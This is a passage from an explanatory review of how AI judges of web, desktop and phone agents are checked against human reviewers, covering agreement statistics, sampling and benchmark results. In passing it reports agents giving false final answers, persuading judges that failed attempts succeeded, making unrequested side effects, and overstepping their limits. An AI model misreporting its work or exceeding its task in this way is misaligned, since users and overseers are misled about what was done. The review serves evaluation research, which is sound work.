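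A negative kappa is more concerning than a low positive one. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether judges notice coding agents overstepping their limits, reports kappas for Gemini 3 Flash of 0.85 on file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of rare violation. It attributes the negative values to rarity, but rarity can pull a positive kappa toward zero without making it negative. A negative value means the judge flagged a smaller share of the real violations than of the clean runs. With very few violations, that could be chance, but it gives no reason to trust the judge on them.

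Percentage agreement estimates how often the judge's verdict will match the reviewers' on a similar mix of runs. Kappa estimates how much of that agreement exceeds what the two pass rates alone would produce. Neither shows which kind of mistake the judge makes, so the error rates must be reported too.

### How much a sample can show

The 86% comes from 100 runs, and another 100 would give a somewhat different figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual way to express this uncertainty. The standard error of a proportion p from n runs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 3.5 percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 86%, from 79% to 93%.

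This method works well with thousands of cases but less well with a hundred. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small benchmarks and found that, at 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The method also breaks down completely when a judge gets everything right, because the standard error is then zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

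(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 86 out of 100 it runs from about 78% to 91%.

The other measures are less certain because they use only some of the runs. Precision uses 34 runs and has an interval of 81% to 98%, while recall uses 44 and has an interval of 58% to 84%. A sample that seems large enough to measure accuracy can therefore leave recall very uncertain.

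Sample size also limits how small a difference between judges a test can detect. Suppose one judge agrees with reviewers 86% of the time and a weaker judge is tested on a separate sample of the same size. The last column gives roughly how low the weaker judge's agreement rate must be for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Runs in each sample | 95% interval around 86% | Weaker judge the test can usually detect |
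|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75% to 93% | 65% |
| 100 | 78% to 91% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 84% to 88% | 81% |

Sixty runs can show that a judge is far better than a coin toss, but not whether it is good or excellent. Even 1,000 runs are too few to reliably distinguish a judge with 86% agreement from one with 84%. Testing both judges on the same runs helps, because the comparison can then ignore runs where both were right or both were wrong. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing models.

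*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that validation studies commonly use whatever cases are at hand and seldom justify how many they use. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study. This is a minimum for making statistical corrections work, and it doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. A judge that matched reviewers on all 30 could still have a true agreement rate as low as 89%.

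All these intervals require the runs to be independent, and often they aren't. If five agents attempt the same task and its instruction is ambiguous, the judge may make the same mistake on all five runs. With 100 runs spread over 20 tasks, and a correlation of 0.5 between the judge's mistakes on runs of one task, the sample gives about as much information as 33 independent runs. The interval around 86% then widens to 70–94%.

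Miller found a similar effect in ordinary benchmarks. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times larger after allowing for the grouping. One remedy is to resample whole tasks rather than single runs when estimating the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, provides this method. Bowyer and colleagues show that even adjusted intervals can be too narrow when there are few tasks, so labelling one run from each of 100 tasks is better than labelling five runs from each of 20.

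Asking the judge again about the same runs doesn't enlarge the sample either. Ma and colleagues ran their judge three times on fixed sets of runs, and the success rates it gave varied by less than two points. This shows the judge is consistent, but it could be making the same mistakes each time.

### Sampling by the judge's verdict

A random sample of runs will contain few failures if the agent is good and few successes if it is bad. Researchers sometimes avoid this by sampling equal numbers of runs the judge passed and runs it failed, but agreement in that sample can differ from agreement across all runs.

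In *HEALTHADMINBENCH*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on a benchmark of hospital paperwork, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a scan. The benchmark divides each task into subtasks, and GPT-5.4 judges those that involve free text. The team took 60 of these subtasks from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, half of which the judge had passed and half failed. Two reviewers from a group of four checked each subtask without seeing the judge's verdict. The reviewers agreed with each other on 56 of the 60 subtasks (93.3%), and 112 of the 120 individual reviews matched the judge's verdict (also 93.3%).

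The paper gives an interval of 84% to 98% for agreement between humans and a narrower interval of 87% to 97% for agreement with the judge. The second interval is calculated as if the 120 reviews were independent, but they come in pairs about the same subtask. Agreement is also measured on single subtasks. A task has about four judged subtasks on average, and a judge with a 93.3% chance of matching reviewers on each would match them on all four only about 76% of the time.

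Bedi and colleagues don't print the full table, but their other figures determine it. Reviewers gave 64 passes in all, the judge's verdicts account for 60, and there were eight mismatches. This is possible only if the counts are as follows:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passed | 58 | 6 |
| Reviewer failed | 2 | 54 |

Precision depends only on the first column. The team drew those subtasks at random from the judge's passes, so 58 out of 60, or 97%, is a direct estimate of precision for this agent. Recall also depends on the second column, because some of the subtasks the judge failed are true successes. The team sampled the same number of subtasks for each column, but in the benchmark as a whole one column may be much larger.

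To estimate recall, each column has to count in proportion to its real share. If the judge passes a share w of all subtasks, then

recall = w × 0.97 / (w × 0.97 + (1 − w) × 0.10),

where 0.10 is the share of reviews that passed a subtask the judge had failed. The same weighting gives the other measures.

| Share of all subtasks the judge passes | Precision | Recall | False-success rate | Accuracy |
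|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 81% | 2% | 92% |
| 50% (the sample as drawn) | 97% | 91% | 4% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 25% | 96% |

The last row may be the closest to reality, because this agent succeeded on 89.7% of all its subtasks in the same setup, although scripts graded most of them. If the judge's pass rate was similar, the judge passed about a quarter of the failures, not 4%. This estimate is fragile because it depends on two reviews. It would be 14% with one and 33% with three.

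*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general rule of multiplying each group's result by its share of the population and adding the products. *Dear Algo* (2026) shows how much this can matter in practice. Its judge decides whether posts on the Threads app are relevant to a user's request. The judge marked 67% of 48,876 posts as relevant, but the team deliberately oversampled the rest for human review. People agreed with the judge on 84 of the 89 sampled posts it had marked relevant, a precision of 94%. Precision needs no weighting because it uses only that group. In the raw sample, the judge found only 84 of the 176 posts that people considered relevant, or 48%. Weighting the groups by their real sizes raises that to about 76%.

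Weighting works only when researchers know how they chose the sample. A collection of hard cases helps find a judge's weaknesses, but researchers usually don't know what share of ordinary cases it represents. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) checked an automatic scorer that combined rules with an AI judge to find invented claims in chatbot answers. For one type of prompt, the scorer's precision was 67% in a sample that overrepresented difficult answers and 96% in a representative one.

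### What a validation report should state

A report on a judge should give the full table of counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need and the interval around it. The table also gives the base rate in the sample. The report should also state how the team chose the runs and, if it sampled by verdict, the judge's pass rate on the whole set. Without that pass rate, nobody can estimate the recall of the judge in *HEALTHADMINBENCH*.

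Interpreting agreement also requires knowing how many people reviewed each run, whether they could see the judge's verdict, and how they settled disputes. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the agent labels come from a majority of three experts and the user labels from one annotator, so the two kappas are measured against labels of different quality.

The report should name the agents and, if possible, give a separate table for each, because an overall score can hide large differences between groups. The scorer that Crayton studied had an overall F1 of 92%, but its rate of false alarms ranged from 3% to 33% across six kinds of prompt. Those groups were small, so the differences could partly be due to chance. But in simulations with biased judges, Arawjo found that even with a kappa of 0.81, there could be a 37% chance of finding a difference between two groups that were really the same. A check on a single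 agent, like the one in *HEALTHADMINBENCH*, can't reveal this kind of bias.

Readers also need to know whether anyone adjusted or selected the judge using the same runs on which agreement was calculated. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments, such as rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements, because the judge then fits those runs better than new ones. Ma and colleagues cite their judge's results on the 100 labeled runs as a reason for choosing it. They had few judges to choose from, so this probably inflates the judge's 86% only slightly, but testing it on new labeled runs would show by how much.

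## Judges of web agents

Researchers began comparing AI judges of web agents with human reviewers in January 2024. They have since retested some of those judges with different agents and reviewers, so readers can see whether high agreement in one study recurs in others.

### The first checks

He and colleagues' WebVoyager judge agreed with human verdicts on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70. Rosset and colleagues note that this kappa was as high as the agreement between the human annotators.

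That result covered one agent and fairly easy tasks on 15 websites. Xue and colleagues later gave 100 of the tasks to an agent that only searched Google and opened one result, and it completed 51 of them. A judge has less to check in a run like that than in one where the agent sets several filters and compares prices.

In April 2024, Pan and colleagues reported that an AI judge agreed with WebArena's rule-based grader on 80.6% of runs. That grader seems to have been a poor reference. When experts later labeled about 310 WebArena runs for AgentRewardBench, the grader matched them on only 77% and failed 55 of the 119 runs they passed. The 80.6% therefore can't be compared with WebVoyager's 85.3%.

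### AgentRewardBench

With AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues could compare AI judges and rule-based graders with the same human labels. The 1,302 runs come from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks come from five existing sets:

- WebArena, the set of self-hosted websites
- VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on pictures
- AssistantBench, which has slow searches for information on live websites
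- WorkArena, which has routine office tasks in business software
- WorkArena++, which combines office tasks into longer ones

Where two of the six experts labeled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

None of the AI judges reached a precision of 70%, so more than three in ten of each judge's passes were wrong. The best, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The rule-based graders had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. These percentages, together with the results for each task set, imply the following counts for the 1,106 test runs.

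| | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based graders |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs passed (of 295) | 245 | 165 |
| Failed runs passed (of 811) | 106 | 32 |
| Agreement with the experts | 86% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The judge and the scripts agreed with the experts almost equally often, but the judge overestimated the agents' success rate and the scripts underestimated it. The agents succeeded on 27% of the runs, compared with 32% according to the judge and 18% according to the scripts.

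The judge's precision was also low partly because there were nearly three failed runs for every successful one. The judge passed only 13% of the failed runs, but that amounted to 106 wrong passes.

Precision varied a great deal between task sets.

| Task set | Runs the experts passed | Precision of the GPT-4o judge | Precision of the rule-based graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 37 | 94.6% | 100% |
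| AssistantBench | 8 | 77.8% | 25.0% |
| WebArena | 119 | 70.2% | 79.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 79 | 63.0% | 85.2% |
| WorkArena++ | 52 | 63.0% | 83.3% |

The AssistantBench figures mean little, because the scripts passed only four runs there and the judge passed nine. The other differences are based on more runs. On VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, more than a third of the judge's passes were wrong.

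The lack of screenshots does not seem to explain the GPT-4o judge's result on VisualWebArena. This version of the judge read the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons, links and headings, instead of a screenshot. But Pan and colleagues' judge, which does receive a screenshot, reached a precision of only 61.2% on the same tasks. Screenshots also made little difference overall. When Lù and colleagues gave the GPT-4o judge screenshots instead of text, its precision fell from 69.8% to 68.1% and its recall from 83.1% to 80.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, precision rose by less than one percentage point and recall fell by about five points.

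Lù and colleagues describe four kinds of judge error. In two of them, the agent's own text contributes to the mistake. The judge fails to notice that the agent's account of a page doesn't match the page, or the agent's reasoning persuades it that a failed attempt worked. The judge may also overlook a detail of the instruction, such as the word "buy" in the cereal task, or misunderstand what an action was meant to do.

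The choice of grader also changed how the agents ranked. On VisualWebArena, the experts passed 36% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 28% of the Claude agent's, but the scripts passed 17% and 24%. On WorkArena++, the scripts ranked the Qwen agent first, but the experts ranked it third. The GPT-4o judge made a similar error on WebArena, where it scored the Qwen agent slightly above the GPT-4o agent, although the experts had scored the Qwen agent nine percentage points lower. Each of these percentages comes from fewer than 100 runs, so a different sample of tasks might also have changed the order.

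### Newer judges on the same runs

Newer judges are more precise on AgentRewardBench, but most of them reject more of the successful runs. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing judge, CUAJudge, and a small open model they had trained for judging. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested recent general models on 292 of the benchmark's runs.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
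|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge (2025) | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 54.3% |

Opus 5.5 passed 56 runs, 50 of them correctly, and rejected 42 of the 92 runs that the experts had passed. The success rate on this sample would be 19% by its verdicts, compared with 32% by the experts'.

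Despite this strictness, Opus was good at telling successes from failures. Subramanian also had each judge give a probability of success, and Opus gave a successful run a higher probability than a failed one 93% of the time, the best result among 18 judges. The verdicts in the table use a cut-off of 50%. A lower one would accept some of the rejected successes but also pass more failed runs. Some of the rejected successes may also be mislabelled, since the expert who reread 30 of them for Rosset and colleagues rejected eight.

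SeekJudge-9B balances precision and recall better than the rule-based graders, and Wan and colleagues report that its F1 is 9.5 points higher. They don't compare it with the GPT-4o judge from 2025, which had an F1 of 75.9%, against 76.6% for SeekJudge-9B. By F1, judges have barely improved on AgentRewardBench since then, although a 9-billion-parameter model can now do about as well as GPT-4o did.

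For the benchmark's other two labels, Subramanian found F1 scores of up to 90% for detecting repeated steps, but no higher than 35% for detecting unnecessary actions with possible side effects. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but recognizing a side effect requires working out what the user wanted and what each action changed.

All the runs in AgentRewardBench come from models available in early 2025, so a judge's high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that it can grade the longer runs of newer agents.

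### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Xue and colleagues built another judge, WebJudge, for their benchmark Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They wanted it to use more than the final screen without processing every screen of a long run.

One of the tasks is to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car-pricing site KBB and sort them by highest price. WebJudge would grade a run on this task in three steps:

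1. A model reads only the instruction and lists its *key points*, which here would include the make, the range of years and the sorting. It must not add requirements that the user didn't state.
2. The model looks at each screenshot separately, describes it, and scores from 1 to 5 how much necessary evidence it contains. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more.
3. The model receives the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

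WebJudge never receives the agent's final answer, because some agents don't give one and others make false claims in it. In one run, an agent had to find cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and its answer listed cars in Wisconsin and California as if they were nearby.

The instructions for the last step are strict about filters. If the user wants something under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the run fails. If the user asks for cars made before 2015, a filter for 2000 to 2014 also fails, although some users might be satisfied with the result. But an agent that searches correctly and finds nothing can still succeed, and an agent doesn't need a filter when the page already shows every item.

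OpenAI's Operator agent failed the Mercedes task because it set the years to 2001–2012. WebJudge's prompt uses the same error as an example of a failure. Xue and colleagues therefore probably wrote some of the rules after looking at runs they later used to measure agreement, which would make WebJudge's agreement with human reviewers somewhat higher than it would be on new runs.

### Agreement on Online-Mind2Web

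To test WebJudge, Xue and colleagues collected runs from six agents on all 300 tasks. At least two people labeled each run, and a third settled disagreements. The next table compares WebJudge with the two judges from 2024, all three using OpenAI's o4-mini. SeeAct has no result for the WebVoyager judge because that judge needs a final answer, which SeeAct doesn't give.

| Agent | Success rate, human labels | Success rate, WebJudge | Agreement, WebJudge | Agreement, WebVoyager judge | Agreement, Pan and colleagues' judge |
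|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% | – | 79.7% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 74.3% | 68.0% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| Average | | | 85.7% | 78.7% | 79.5% |

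WebJudge agrees with people less often on the two strongest agents, Claude 3.7 and Operator, mostly because those agents have higher success rates. When an agent succeeds on about half its tasks, the judge and the reviewers are less likely to agree by chance. Based on the figures in the table, WebJudge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.65 for Claude 3.7 and 0.66 for Operator, about the same as for three of the four weaker agents.

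Pan and colleagues' judge has a more serious problem with the stronger agents, because it receives only the last screenshot and Operator's runs often have more than 100. When Xue and colleagues grouped Operator's runs by length, both older judges did much worse on the longer ones, while WebJudge still agreed with people fairly often at 80 steps.

The choice of model affects whether WebJudge passes too many runs or too few. With GPT-4o it was lenient, passing 72% of Operator's runs when human reviewers passed 61%. With o4-mini it passed slightly fewer of every agent's runs than the reviewers did. On AgentRewardBench, where Xue and colleagues used a more general prompt, WebJudge had a precision of 73.7% and a recall of 71.2% with GPT-4o, compared with 82.0% and 47.8% with o4-mini.

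WebJudge calls a model separately for every screenshot, which is expensive for long runs. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to score the screenshots, and left the other two steps to o4-mini. Average agreement with human reviewers was 87.0% across the six agents, and 86.0% for the three agents whose runs were not in the training data.

Ohio State University's NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, now publishes separate leaderboards for human grading and WebJudge. It asks people to run WebJudge with o4-mini and to remove anything the agent wrote from the list of actions, because such text leads to many false successes. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers human grading of all 300 runs for $3,500. The company says WebJudge's success rates are off by 6 to 10%, but it has a financial interest in human grading. In Xue and colleagues' results,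 the gap averaged 3.8 percentage points and reached nine for Claude 3.7.

### CUAVerifierBench

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft tested WebJudge and the WebVoyager judge on new runs as part of their work on their own judge, the Universal Verifier. Their dataset, CUAVerifierBench, has two parts, both made up of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labeled 140 runs on the WebTailBench task set. Annotators hired through Browserbase labeled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark WebJudge was designed for.

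The outside annotators practiced on ten runs with known answers. At least two people then judged each run, first without the Universal Verifier's verdict and then with it. Even before seeing the verdict, they had a list of criteria that the Universal Verifier had written.

Annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts (16.6% of the total) in the second stage. Of these, 31 went from success to failure, and only one change went against the Universal Verifier. One annotator described a run in which the agent had to list neighborhood maps of Brooklyn. The agent reached the right page and extracted the names but never gave the user the list, an omission the annotator had overlooked at first. In another run, the agent set a filter for weekly house cleaning on one platform, then recommended a provider from a different source without confirming that this provider offered weekly visits.

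These examples look like real corrections, but the annotators had no similar explanations from WebJudge or the WebVoyager judge. If the Universal Verifier's explanations sometimes led them to choose the wrong label, the labels would favor it over the other two judges. Even the first-stage labels aren't fully independent of the Universal Verifier, because the annotators worked from its criteria.

Agreement between annotators on the outcome rose from 79.6% in the first stage to 82.5% in the second. But kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53, because far fewer runs counted as successes in the second stage.

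Rosset and colleagues then compared the older judges with the final labels. For the Online-Mind2Web runs, these are the labels from the second stage.

| Judge and model | Accuracy, 140 in-house runs | Kappa, in-house runs | Accuracy, 106 Online-Mind2Web runs | Kappa, Online-Mind2Web runs | False-success rate, Online-Mind2Web runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 67% | 0.31 | 48% | 0.13 | 60% |
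| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 70% | 0.43 | 74% | 0.36 | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 72% | 0.44 | 64% | 0.26 | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0.33 | 74% | 0.31 | 26% |

The WebVoyager judge agreed with human reviewers on 85.3% of runs in 2024 but on 48% in the later test, although it was using a newer model. WebJudge's agreement fell from 85.7% to 64% on tasks from its own benchmark. Replacing the models with GPT-5.2 made both judges stricter. This improved accuracy on the Online-Mind2Web runs, most of which had failed, but made WebJudge less accurate on the in-house runs, most of which had succeeded.

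### Why WebJudge did worse on the new runs

The low number of successes explains little of the drop in kappa, even though kappa depends on the base rate. Calculated from the published figures, only 17 of the 106 runs (16%) succeeded, compared with 39% in Xue and colleagues' study. In that study, WebJudge passed about 9% of failed runs and rejected about 23% of successful ones. With the same error rates on the 106 runs, its kappa would have fallen only from 0.69 to about 0.62, and its accuracy would have risen to 89%.

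WebJudge had been somewhat strict in one study but was very lenient in the other, because it passed about 36 of the 89 failed runs, or 40%. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate is unlikely to be below 31%.

Part of the reason is probably that the two teams asked reviewers to judge different things. Xue and colleagues' annotators labeled runs from the instruction, the actions and the screenshots, the same kinds of evidence WebJudge receives. Rosset and colleagues also held the agent responsible for its final answer. WebJudge doesn't read the answer, so it can't detect that an agent found the maps of Brooklyn but never listed them. Rosset and colleagues also fail almost any run with an unrequested side effect, but WebJudge's prompt has no rule about such side effects.

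WebJudge's rules deal mostly with filters and sorting, which caused 58% of Operator's errors in the original study. They are less useful for an agent that sets the right filters and then reports the wrong result. This limitation matters more for an agent that often makes false claims. On Online-Mind2Web, the Universal Verifier found that Fara-7B invented or contradicted something an average of 0.9 times per run, compared with 0.4 for an agent built on GPT-5.

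As well as seeing the agent's final answer, a judge has to check it against the screens. Although the WebVoyager judge reads the answer, with GPT-4o it passed even more of the failed runs than WebJudge did.

The two-stage labeling also accounts for some of the drop. Based on the published figures, the annotators appear to have counted about 29 runs as successes before they saw the Universal Verifier's reasons and 17 afterward. Any of the 12 relabeled runs that WebJudge had passed became a false success. Even if WebJudge had passed all 12, it would still have passed about 24 of the 77 runs that failed under the first labels, or 31%, so the relabeling can't explain most of the increase from 9%.

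WebJudge does reasonably well on at least one new set of runs. When Wang and colleagues adapted its prompts to phone apps and ran it with GPT-5-mini, it matched human labels on 87.6% of 931 runs, although the released WebJudge-7B matched them on only 76.3%. Relabeling a sample of the original six agents' runs under Rosset and colleagues' rules could separate the effect of the agent from that of the labeling standard. The OSU NLP Group has published its human labels and WebJudge's results for Online-Mind2Web, so the new labels could be compared with both.

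## Judges of desktop and phone agents

The result of a task on a website usually appears on a page, but on a computer or phone it is often a saved file, a changed setting or a new entry in an app's database, and the agent may finish without opening a screen that shows it. *CUARewardBench* describes an agent that successfully compressed a picture to under 600 KB in GIMP, an image editor, although no screenshot shows the file's size. Wang and colleagues describe a phone agent that added several songs to a playing queue from a pop-up menu. Human reviewers passed the run, but judges failed it because the agent never opened the queue.

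Neither study attributes many errors to changes that no screen shows. *CUARewardBench* attributes only one of its best model's 53 errors to this cause. Wang and colleagues examined 48 runs that at least four of five judging methods misjudged when using GPT-5-mini. In seven of them, no screen showed the change. In another 12, an earlier screen showed that the agent had succeeded, but the judges relied too heavily on the last screen. For example, one agent created the right folder and then moved to a different location.

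These counts probably understate the problem. Wang and colleagues' reviewers also worked from recordings, so if a file was wrong in a way that no screen showed, the reviewers and the judge would probably both have passed the run, and the study would have counted their shared mistake as agreement. Finding such a mistake requires a script or a judge that can inspect the machine.

### Desktop runs in CUARewardBench

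The 272 desktop runs in *CUARewardBench* cover ten kinds of task, and the team kept the numbers of successes (139) and failures (133) close. Annotators passed a run if the computer's final state matched the instruction and the agent had made no unrequested change that somebody would have to undo. Harmless extra clicks didn't count against a run. The paper doesn't report how often annotators agreed with each other, so we can't compare the judges' agreement with annotators to a human rate.

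The team tested seven open-weight models and used two prompts for judging whole runs. The looser prompt has the model describe each screenshot and then decide whether the final state satisfies the instruction. The stricter prompt also requires the model to list unnecessary steps, find the first error and suggest a better action.

In the next table, precision for failures is the share of runs the judge marked as failed that the annotators also marked as failed. Recall for failures is the share of truly failed runs that the judge marked as failed.

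| Judge | Precision, successes | Recall, successes | Precision, failures | Recall, failures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, looser prompt | 76.8% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.5V, stricter prompt | 82.9% | 77.0% | 77.6% | 83.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, stricter prompt | 80.0% | 69.1% | 71.7% | 82.0% | 75.4% |
| SE-WSM-7B, stricter prompt | 70.0% | 20.1% | 52.2% | 91.0% | 54.8% |
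| All three of the first judges, majority vote | 81.6% | 86.3% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 83.1% |
| The same three, verdict only if unanimous | 89.8% | 56.8% | 93.3% | 63.2% | 59.9% |

With the looser prompt, GLM-4.5V passed 39 failed runs and rejected 10 successful ones. With the stricter prompt, it passed fewer failed runs (22) but rejected more successful ones (32), so its total errors changed little.

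SE-WSM-7B, a small model trained to judge computer-use runs, was less accurate than the model it was built from, which reached 59.6% with the same prompt. SE-WSM-7B recognized only a fifth of the successful runs. Its training data came from just 43 tasks, all in the Chrome browser.

The published percentages are detailed enough to recover GLM-4.5V's errors for each kind of task. These are the results with the looser prompt:

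| Kind of task | Failed runs the judge passed | Successful runs the judge failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several applications | 2 of 19 | 0 of 17 | 94% |
| VLC (media player) | 1 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 90% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 88% |
| VS Code (code editor) | 5 of 16 | 0 of 14 | 83% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 4 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 82% |
| GIMP | 5 of 11 | 0 of 15 | 81% |
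| Chrome | 6 of 14 | 0 of 16 | 80% |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 75% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 5 of 14 | 2 of 12 | 73% |
| Operating system | 6 of 12 | 1 of 14 | 73% |

Tasks that span several applications were the easiest to judge, though they are presumably harder for agents. Even Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much weaker model, had a precision of 93% on them, compared with 47% on Writer tasks. But all the judges graded the same 36 runs, so a few unusually obvious failures could explain the pattern.

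Some of the judge's errors involved small details. An agent that had to strike through a line of text missed the last few characters, and the judge passed it. Other errors came from gaps in the judge's knowledge of the software. When a user wanted larger text, an agent magnified the whole screen, and the judge did not account for Ubuntu's separate settings for text size and screen magnification. Reasoning errors were the most common kind, at 19 of the 53. In one case, the judge correctly identified that the agent had set the decimal separator to a comma, then rejected that conclusion later in its reasoning.

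Requiring three judges to agree made their verdicts more reliable but left many runs without a verdict. The unanimous method in the table returned a verdict on 178 of the 272 runs and was right on 163 of them, or 92%. A majority vote of the same judges would have been right on only 63 of the other 94, so the unanimous method is more reliable largely because it sets aside the hard runs.

Asking the same judge twice helped much less. Two rounds of GLM-4.5V with the stricter prompt gave the same verdict on 232 runs, but that verdict was right 83% of the time, barely better than a single round.

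Discarding a third of the runs may be fine for a developer collecting training examples, but it could bias a measurement of an agent's success rate because the discarded runs aren't a random sample. The team also designed the combination after studying these 272 runs, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

### Six methods and five models for phone agents

Wang and colleagues drew their 931 runs from 289 tasks in six existing Android benchmarks, several of which come with their own AI judge. Nine graduate students labeled the runs, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion. About 53% of the runs succeeded.

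The team adapted five judging methods from earlier benchmarks and wrote a simple one for comparison. It then ran each method with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Main evidence for the verdict | Accuracy, worst to best model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and a text outline of the screen | 76.4% to 83.8% | 79.6% |
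| A3, essential states | Screenshots checked against a list of sub-goals | 78.1% to 83.7% | 81.0% |
| AndroidArena | Text record of actions and screen elements | 79.0% to 88.2% | 84.7% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked on them | 80.1% to 90.6% | 85.5% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen elements and a summary of steps | 82.8% to 89.3% | 86.1% |
| Simple method | Actions and up to 48 small screenshots | 84.9% to 90.9% | 87.7% |

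The simple method was significantly more accurate in 15 of its 25 comparisons with the other methods and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it was as accurate as the SPA-Bench method but used about 3,500 tokens (units of text or image data) per run, compared with 21,900.

Most of the simple method's advantage over judges that see only the end of a run seems to come from the earlier screenshots. Its accuracy with GPT-5-mini fell from 90.8% to 83.8% when it was given only the last screenshot. Eight screenshots spread evenly through the run were enough to reach 89.6%. Adding a text outline of the screen made almost no difference. These runs were short, though, and only 12 of the 931 had more than 48 screens.

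Across all 30 combinations, the choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model explained 21%. The two A3 methods account for most of the method's share. Without them, the method explained 11% and the model 49%. The team excluded them after seeing that they were the weakest, so the second result is less reliable, but it suggests that a better model helps more than a more elaborate procedure once a judge has adequate evidence.

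Much of the remaining variation came from particular pairings of judging method and model. The SPA-Bench method was among the best with GPT-5-mini and among the worst with Qwen, which passed nearly every successful run but also many failed ones. A team that changes the model behind its judge therefore needs to test the new pairing.

This comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the older methods. SPA-Bench's original judge first compares the final screen with items that people listed for each task. Wang and colleagues dropped this stage because the other five benchmarks have no such lists.

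For the AndroidWorld runs, the team also compared the human labels with the results of scripts that read the device's state. The scripts matched the labels 94.6% of the time, and the simple method with GPT-5-mini matched them 92.2% of the time. The scripts passed 87.2% of the successful runs, while the web scripts in AgentRewardBench passed only 55.9% of the successful runs there.

The difference was larger when the team used these graders to train a phone agent. The agent's success rate on AndroidWorld's easy tasks reached 54.6% when the scripts supplied the rewards and 45.4% when the GPT-5-mini judge did. Part of that gap is to be expected, because the scripts also graded the final test.

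### Validation inside agent benchmarks

Teams that build agent benchmarks often check their own judges on a sample of runs. For *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built 26 iPhone apps filled with one fictional user's messages, purchases and travel plans, and wrote 133 tasks that depend on them. Their judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, receives the agent's screenshots, actions and final answer, along with a rubric for the task.

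Four annotators graded 128 runs by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent. The judge agreed with them on 114 runs (89%), with a kappa of 0.77. It wrongly marked six runs as successes and eight as failures.

Kappa between the judge and each annotator ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. The annotator with the lowest kappa disagreed with the judge on eight of 47 runs and the one with the highest on one of 27, a difference that chance could produce. Each annotator graded a separate set of runs, so the range is weak evidence of different standards among them, and the study can't measure how often they would have agreed with each other.

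On the 1,094 rubric criteria, the judge was too lenient 79 times and too strict 69 times. It made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections but was wrong on 15% of the criteria about what the agent reported. Agreement was slightly lower on criteria (86%) than on whole runs. This can happen because a failed run often misses several criteria, so the judge can misgrade one and still reach the right verdict.

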